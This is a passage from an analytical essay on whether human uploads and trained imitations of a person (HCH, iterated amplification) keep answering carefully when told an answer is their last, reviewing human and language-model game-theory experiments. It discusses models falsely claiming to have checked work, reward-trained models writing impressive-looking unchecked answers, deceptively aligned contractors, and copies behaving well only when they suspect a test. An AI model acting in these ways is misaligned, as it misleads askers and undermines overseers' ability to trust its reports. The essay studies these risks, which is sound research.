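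Caplan answered that this research is about people who can quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit and built a bomb quickly because they feared for their lives. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson asked Caplan to name any highly productive workers who were robot-like in Caplan's sense, and said that the most productive people he knew were not. Hanson then read about the economics of slavery and reported, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, that he still couldn't find a reason to expect all ems to be slaves, let alone docile ones.

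Hanson is more convincing about temperament, because Caplan offers little evidence that meek people do the best work. But Caplan is right that whoever chooses the copies has great power over how they behave. Both would expect a typical copy to work hard in its last hour, but they disagree about whether it would do so as a loyal clan member or an obedient servant.

A very compliant copy may not be much use to someone who wants a true answer. It might tell her what she seems to want to hear, or struggle with a confused question without pointing out the confusion. Hanson expects ems to have a milder version of this fault, flattering their bosses more than people do now and criticising them less.

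Terror is also less effective when the operator is going to delete the copy regardless. Stalin's scientists would live if the bomb worked, but the copy dies however well it answers. A threat of pain could still frighten it, but only if the operator can judge the answer before deleting the copy. If nobody knows the answer to a question, a frightened copy is safest writing something that looks impressive. Caplan's trial runs wouldn't help much with such questions, because they show how much a person can do on tasks that someone knows how to mark.

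### What an employer could still offer

The threat of dismissal has no effect on a copy that is about to be deleted, but several of the other remedies still work in some form. The operator can hold back a payment, as Ben did with Ann, and give it to the original. Suppose the copy in the second row of the table values Hugh's money half as much as its own, and someone has a one in four chance of discovering a careless answer. The copy needs 1 more unit of incentive to take care, so the payment has to be at least 8 units, because 8 × ½ × ¼ = 1. The operator can also wait to pay until any mistakes have been discovered. But no payment to Hugh will influence a copy that doesn't care about him at all.

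Generous treatment in advance is unusually cheap when the worker can be copied. Slate Star Codex describes an em who goes on holiday every day and makes a thousand copies each morning. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant holiday and starts work in a good mood, but the employer has paid for only one em's holidays. A copy of Hugh would likewise remember any kindness the operator had shown him. If reciprocity survives in the last round, as it did for about half of the workers in Vienna, that kindness could be worth its cost.

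The operator can also let the copy retire instead of deleting it. If every copy may retire regardless of what it writes, the offer gives it no selfish reason to be careful, but it removes a grievance and probably some fear. If only good answers earn retirement, the copy is no longer in a last round, but the operator must be able to recognise a good answer.

The operator could instead run a thousand copies on the same question and keep the one with the best answer. If the others are all careful, a copy that shirks gives up a one in a thousand chance of survival. For that chance to make up the missing unit, the copy would have to value survival at 1,000 units, or 250 times the effort of answering well. Someone who badly wants to live might easily value it that highly, and would also do whatever they could to impress the judge.

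Hugh could settle the terms before anyone copies him. In the fictional *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a man called LoadBear sets conditions for strangers who want to run new copies of him. They must not torture a copy, must let it contact people outside, and must either free it or give it a reasonable chance to pay off the cost of its creation. A new copy keeps its side of the bargain to survive in the short term and the long term. A copy that lasts an hour has no long term, so Hugh would need to offer something in place of long-term survival, such as a payment to a cause that he, and therefore the copy, believes in.

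Hiding from a copy that a question is its last may offend it if it finds out. If anyone tells Hugh, his later copies will remember.

Finally, an operator can test a copy's final behavior in advance, which an employer can't do because an employee has only one last day. The operator can tell a copy that its next answer will be its last, give it a question with a known answer, check the result, and start again from the same saved state with a different question. After a hundred runs, the operator would know a good deal about how Hugh behaves at the end. The copies can't learn from earlier endings the way Selten and Stoecker's students did, because none of them remembers one. They might guess that they are being tested and be careful only for that reason, but this will do no harm as long as they can't tell the test questions from the real ones.

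## When the copy is a trained imitation

Nobody can yet make a literal copy of Hugh, but engineers could build a trained imitation, a model that has learned from many of Hugh's answers to predict what he would say. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) defines this version of HCH as a prediction algorithm's guess at what a human would say after consulting the same algorithm. Christiano expects it to be less accurate than a direct prediction of what the whole tree of humans would say, but easier to build.

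Engineers would build it in stages. Hugh first answers questions alone, and a model learns to predict his answers. He then answers harder questions with that model's help, and a second model learns to predict those answers. Each round of this process, known as iterated amplification, adds a level to the tree. As Rafael Harth notes in a comment under paulfchristiano's post, reaching the full tree would take infinitely many rounds of training, so any real system has to stop short of it.

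The four-premise argument about the literal copy doesn't fully apply to such a model. A model doesn't get tired or bored, and it is doubtful that it gives up anything it cares about by answering carefully. If it is careful, it learned this from careful answers written by people who expected to be at work the next day.

### Care learned from people who have futures

Suppose Hugh writes ten thousand answers over two years as a paid contractor. He checks his lemmas partly because he is curious and partly because a supervisor reads some of his work and will decide whether to renew his contract. The training record contains his questions and answers but not his reasons. A model that predicts the record well will write the kind of answer Hugh wrote when he wanted his contract renewed, although it has no contract. Strategic care is therefore much less of a problem here than it was for the literal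 copy, which would know that its reason for care had gone.

Whether the model stays careful at the end depends on whether it learned to predict what Hugh writes at his desk in reply to a given question, or what he would write in whatever situation the input describes. Hugh's recorded answers fit both possibilities, because he had a future every time he answered. If an operator adds a sentence saying that the answerer will be deleted after replying, the first kind of model will answer as usual, but the second will predict what Hugh would write in his last hour. If most of his care was strategic, the accurate prediction is a careless answer.

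A model could even learn this directly from the record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contractors wrote 100 of the ten thousand answers on their last day, and that half of those were careless instead of the usual 5 percent. If nothing in the input identifies those answers, the model learns that 5.45 percent of all answers are careless, barely more than usual. If the input includes the date and the contract's end date, a good predictor learns to write a careless answer half of the time when the two match.

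Developers can leave the last-day answers out of the training data, but this won't remove everything the model knows about endings. They usually start from a model already trained on a large amount of general text, some of it written by or about people who stopped trying after giving notice.

An operator can ask a predictor for the answer Hugh would give on an ordinary working day, with his supervisor due to read it that evening. This is honest, because the request only specifies which of Hugh's possible answers she wants. She would be lying if she told a literal copy in its last hour that it was in that situation.

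Imitation is less reassuring about honesty. When Hugh writes "I have checked this lemma", he has spent an afternoon checking it. The model can learn to write the same sentence without checking anything. Its claim is then false, even though Hugh's record is honest and nobody had a motive to deceive. A dislike of lying, which keeps many people honest when nobody can catch them, doesn't prevent this. The asker has to see the steps of the proof or get someone else to check them.

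Christiano also describes a version trained with reinforcement learning to produce whatever answer a human evaluator will rate most highly. This model doesn't inherit Hugh's working habits. If the evaluator can't tell a checked lemma from an unchecked one, training gives the model no reason to check any lemma, whether it comes first or last. The model is more like the frightened copy in the previous section, whose safest option was to write something that looked impressive.

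### A question about H's motives

In Christiano's *AMA* (2021), an online question session, Joe Collman asked whether the motives of H, the human whom the model imitates, were an insignificant problem, a manageable one or a hard part of the scheme. Even if H tried to answer every training question directly, Collman argued, the best predictor of H would account for how H's enthusiasm, focus and frustration varied between questions. In new circumstances, it would then produce what H would really produce, which might not be an answer to the question.

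Collman worried more about H's ambition to do good than about laziness. An altruistic H with enormous computing power may decide that answering a dull question would waste it, and reply with something more important. Collman expected the reply to be true and useful in most cases, but he couldn't rule out that H would deceive the asker for her own good. Choosing better people wouldn't solve the problem, because a more capable system gives up more by answering a trivial question. He therefore predicted that "every H would have their price", and was most confident of this about rational and altruistic people.

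This complicates the case for choosing kind people, which the last-round experiments seemed to support. Concern for others keeps the copy careful only while a careful answer is the most useful thing it can offer them. That concern also makes faults harder to find, because operators have to distinguish cases where the copy ignores the question for good reasons from cases where something has gone wrong.

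Christiano replied that he mostly didn't consider this a major issue, though he wasn't sure exactly where he and Collman disagreed. He pictured H as a process that an organisation runs, much like existing data labelling. Outside contractors would write answers, and staff would discuss difficult cases with them and with each other. The organisation would keep collecting answers to the kinds of question that matter, so the scheme wouldn't depend on guesses about how H would behave in strange new situations. If a model's outputs began to include bribes or threats to the contractors, the staff would flag the model and coach the contractors. Each contractor's job would also require few value judgments and no great creativity or wisdom.

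He accepted that contractors will sometimes do sloppy work if nobody can monitor them, and that a member of an engineering team might slack off on questions they didn't care about. But he thought most such errors would not make the whole system pursue harmful aims. He was more concerned that a model's highly optimised outputs might lead H into harmful behaviour, and he did not think H's motives were "a large part of the story".

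This is a fairly convincing reply to the worry about laziness in a trained imitation. It doesn't address the same worry about a literal copy, because coaching and monitoring work mainly on people who will be back tomorrow. The scheme works because the contractors expect to return, and the model benefits by imitating the work they produce.

Christiano was also answering a question about danger, and an error that is harmless in his sense can still ruin an answer. In a comment under *Humans Consulting HCH*, someone asked him what a tree of ten levels could do if each person had a day to think and could ask the level below ten questions. He guessed that, depending on the person and with a small extension to the scheme, it might get from no calculus to general relativity. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion working days. If one day's work in a million is careless, the tree produces more than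 a thousand careless answers, and the result depends on whether people higher up notice them. Supervisors can coach contractors only about faults they can recognise, and a leaking pipe is easier to recognise than a subtle gap in a proof.

Collman agreed that he had been thinking too much of an isolated human, but he still suspected a significant problem. The organisation wants to teach the model to answer well, but it trains the model on the output of people who have their own reasons for trying to do so. A capable model might infer those reasons from the pattern of their errors. For example, a contractor might prefer to use the system to say something more beneficial, and give direct answers only to avoid being removed from the project. Collman called such a person deceptively aligned, meaning that they do what their overseers want only because it serves some other aim, and he thought it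 unsafe to train a model on their work. He added that real questions may contain clues that training questions lacked, such as how powerful the asker is.

The imitators in Gächter and Falk's Vienna experiment resemble this contractor. They worked hard in return for good wages for nine rounds, then chose the minimum effort in the tenth. Suppose someone trains one model on the imitators' first nine rounds and another on those of the genuine reciprocators. The two sets of records look much the same, so the two models should be similar, and neither has seen a last round. Collman's contractor is dangerous to the extent that his motive shows in the record. If it doesn't show, the model can't learn it there, and what it does in the tenth round depends on how it generalises. Collman allowed that the worry might disappear under closer scrutiny.

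### Language models in a known last round

Developers first train current language models to predict text by many people, not to imitate any one person, and then train them further to follow instructions and be helpful. But the text still came from people who had future interactions to consider, and researchers can have the models play the same games as the students in the earlier experiments.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of these games measured cooperation, including a prisoner's dilemma with Ann and Ben's payoffs. The prompt gave the current round number and the total number of rounds, so a model in round ten had the information it needed to recognise that the game was ending. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated, averaged over the cooperation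 games.

| | Round one | Round nine | Round ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic)** | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic)** | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro (Google)** | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| **GPT-4.1 (OpenAI)** | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| **GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI)** | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro played much like an experienced student. Over 61 games, it cooperated at least 54 percent of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano cooperated no more than 2.7 percent of the time in any round, so its rate could hardly fall in the last one. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no end-game effect, cooperating in 40 of its 72 games in round nine and 41 in round ten.

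The opponents probably explain most of why the rate was only 57 percent. The nine most advanced models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against simple scripts such as tit-for-tat and constant defection, once for each combination of game and script. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after a defection. At those rates, it would cooperate 57 percent of the time in round ten if about 59 percent of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. That would mean it returned a partner's cooperation in the last round more than nine times in ten, compared with about two in ten among the second movers at Tilburg. This is only a reconstruction, because Affonso pools the response rates over all rounds.

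Affonso concludes that the advanced Claude models seem to value cooperation for its own sake, whereas the Gemini 3 models build a reputation and then exploit it, as in the theory of Kreps and colleagues. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. The Gemini models wrote about trust and reputation up to round nine and about strategy and defection in round ten, while the Claude models still referred to fairness and mutual benefit at the end. But Affonso concedes that the Claude models may just not be inclined to reason backward from the final round.

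The Gemini models may also have been repeating what they learned from their training text, which includes game theory textbooks and papers on the prisoner's dilemma. The textbooks say that a selfish player defects in the last round, and most add that the player also defects in every earlier round, which Gemini 3 Pro did not do. It may have applied only the first step of the argument, as Kagel and McGee's teams did, or it may have learned the pattern from descriptions of how people play, and its choices would look the same in either case.

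These results may not hold for the next version of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32.2 percent of last rounds, and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, in 58.9 percent. Over all rounds, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3 percent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Developers have since released newer models, so an operator who wants to know how a current model behaves at the end of an interaction has to test that model.

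### A game that will probably end soon

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance that a game would end after each round. They put two language models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, into tournaments with ten scripted strategies. The payoffs were the same as Ann and Ben's, so selfish players can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 0.5.

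| Chance of ending after each round | Continuation probability | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o Mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| **25%** | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| **75%** | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed on the side of the threshold where, in theory, it should. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase. When the chance of ending was 75 percent, Gemini grew from two of the 24 players to sixteen, and GPT-4o Mini was gone by the third phase.

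Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o Mini as trusting to the point of ruin, and say that its cooperation soared when it should have fallen. The rise may have a more mundane explanation. With a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, a game lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves are opening moves. A model that habitually opens by cooperating, and defects only when provoked, will cooperate more often because opponents have less time to provoke it. This could happen even if the probability in the prompt had no effect on the model's choices.

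The prompt also told both models to maximise their total score. Gemini followed this instruction, and GPT-4o Mini either didn't or couldn't work out how. Gemini's defection is therefore poor evidence that it would neglect a question, since following that prompt would mean answering carefully. GPT-4o Mini's cooperation is also poor evidence of good will. Unlike these models, the students in the earlier experiments had to decide for themselves how much they cared about money.

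A model can mention the end of a game in its written reasons and still reason incorrectly about it. In one game with a 25 percent chance of ending after each round, Gemini was playing against a generous version of tit-for-tat, which forgives one defection in ten. By the fourth round, the opponent had cooperated once and defected twice. Gemini then defected, writing that the game might end at any time and that it should therefore go for short-term points. But on average three more rounds would follow, and against this opponent Gemini would have earned about three or four points more by cooperating from then on than by defecting throughout. Gemini couldn't have been sure which strategy it was facing, but the opponent's cooperation in the first round gave it some evidence.

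Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, and none of the games had a known last round. The results show how a model responds when future interaction becomes unlikely but remains possible. A copy that suspects its deletion may be only a test is in the same position.

### Models that take no notice of the ending

Smaller models sometimes behave as if the game were not about to end. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used six Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from half a billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Groups of four copies played a ten-round public goods game. Each received 20 tokens a round, and every token paid into the common fund returned 0.4 tokens to each member.

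In an earlier experiment with the same rules, students in St. Gallen reduced their contributions by an average of 0.91 tokens a round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. When Teo made the final round explicit, the largest model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings he tried.

The largest model did respond to whether the game had a fixed end. After the extra training in following instructions, it contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when there was no fixed end. It also gave more when it predicted that the others would give more, to about the same degree as people do. Teo thinks the model has learned a typical level of cooperation for each kind of game and applies it from start to finish, without working out how much to give in the current round.

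Teo also tested versions without the extra training, which had learned only to predict text. These were the closest in the study to pure imitation, and they responded to neither kind of horizon, whatever their size. So a model can learn from a great deal of human writing and still not reproduce one of the most reliable patterns in human play. This helps an operator who doesn't want that pattern, but it is a problem for the whole idea of trained imitation, which depends on the model doing in a new situation what the person would do.

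The lack of a drop in cooperation may have different causes in Qwen and Claude Opus 4.6. Teo suggests that reasoning backward may appear only in models larger than the ones he tested, and a model that can't do it isn't making a decision about the last round. Opus 4.6 may be able to work out that defecting would earn more and cooperate anyway, like the three students in Selten and Stoecker's experiment who wrote that they cooperated on principle. A researcher could first ask each model how many rounds are left and which move would earn it the most points. If the model answers both questions correctly and still cooperates, a failure to anticipate the end can't explain its cooperation.

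### Horizons that nobody mentioned, and answers that never arrived

A model can respond to an ending only if the prompt reveals it. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven models play a prisoner's dilemma that always lasted 15 rounds. In the first version, they compared the results with the prediction from backward induction. In the corrected version, they explain that the prompt gave the models the current round number but not the total. The comparison therefore made no sense, and steady cooperation through round 15 doesn't show how the models would act in a round they knew was the last.

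The correction also removes an apparent fall in cooperation. Each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and one model, Kimi K2, often used them all on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. The software recorded empty answers as defections, which happened in 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. In the uncorrected records, cooperation among all the models seemed to decline to 76 percent. This could have been mistaken for an end-game effect, but it came largely from Kimi K2's empty answers. Among the moves that models actually made, cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent throughout.

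The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the rules of the game. In another of the games, each player receives a secret number from one to six and claims to have that number or a higher one, and the opponent can challenge the claim. GPT-4o Mini bluffed on 8 percent of its low numbers under the original instructions, and on 65 to 67 percent when Pechon-Elkins and Chun reworded the same rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed on about 59 percent under every wording. Only the original instructions used the word "bluff", and the new ones displayed the range of permitted claims more prominently, so it isn't clear which change affected GPT-4o Mini. Adding a sentence that announces a model's deletion also changes the wording of a prompt, and might affect the model's answers for reasons unrelated to the future.

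### From a last move to a last answer

In all these games, a model's last move was to pick an option or an amount. Cooperating takes no more work than defecting, whereas answering a hard question carefully takes a long chain of steps, any of which a model could skip. A model might defect in round ten but check a lemma thoroughly because that is its task, or cooperate to the end but state a guess as a fact. Affonso found that a model's cooperation rate didn't even predict how much it would demand in bargaining, which resembles these games far more than checking a proof does.

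Researchers could test this directly by giving a model questions with known answers, each with a tempting shortcut that leads to a plausible mistake. In some prompts they would tell the model that more questions will follow, in others that this is its final answer before deletion, and in a third group neither. A fourth group would contain an equally startling sentence unrelated to the future, to separate the effect of an ending from the effect of an odd remark. Graders who don't know which prompt produced which answer would mark accuracy and honesty separately. They could measure honesty, for instance, by counting how often a model claims to have checked something that it plainly hasn't. If 90 percent of the answers are normally correct, the researchers would need about 700 questions for each kind of prompt to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 85 percent.

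To test whether a model learns people's end-game effect, researchers would need to control the training data. They could hire contractors for a fixed period, record their answers through the last day, and train two models on those answers, with the number of days left in the contract included in only the first model's input. If the contractors had grown careless at the end, the first model should give careless answers when its input shows zero days left and careful ones when it shows thirty. The researchers could then tell the second model, which was trained without that number, that an answer is its last and see whether it reacts.

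If a model did answer worse after such a statement, the operator could usually leave it out. But she can't be sure of removing every clue, and a model trained on people's writing may have learned to guess when the end is near, as Duffy and colleagues' subjects seem to have done.
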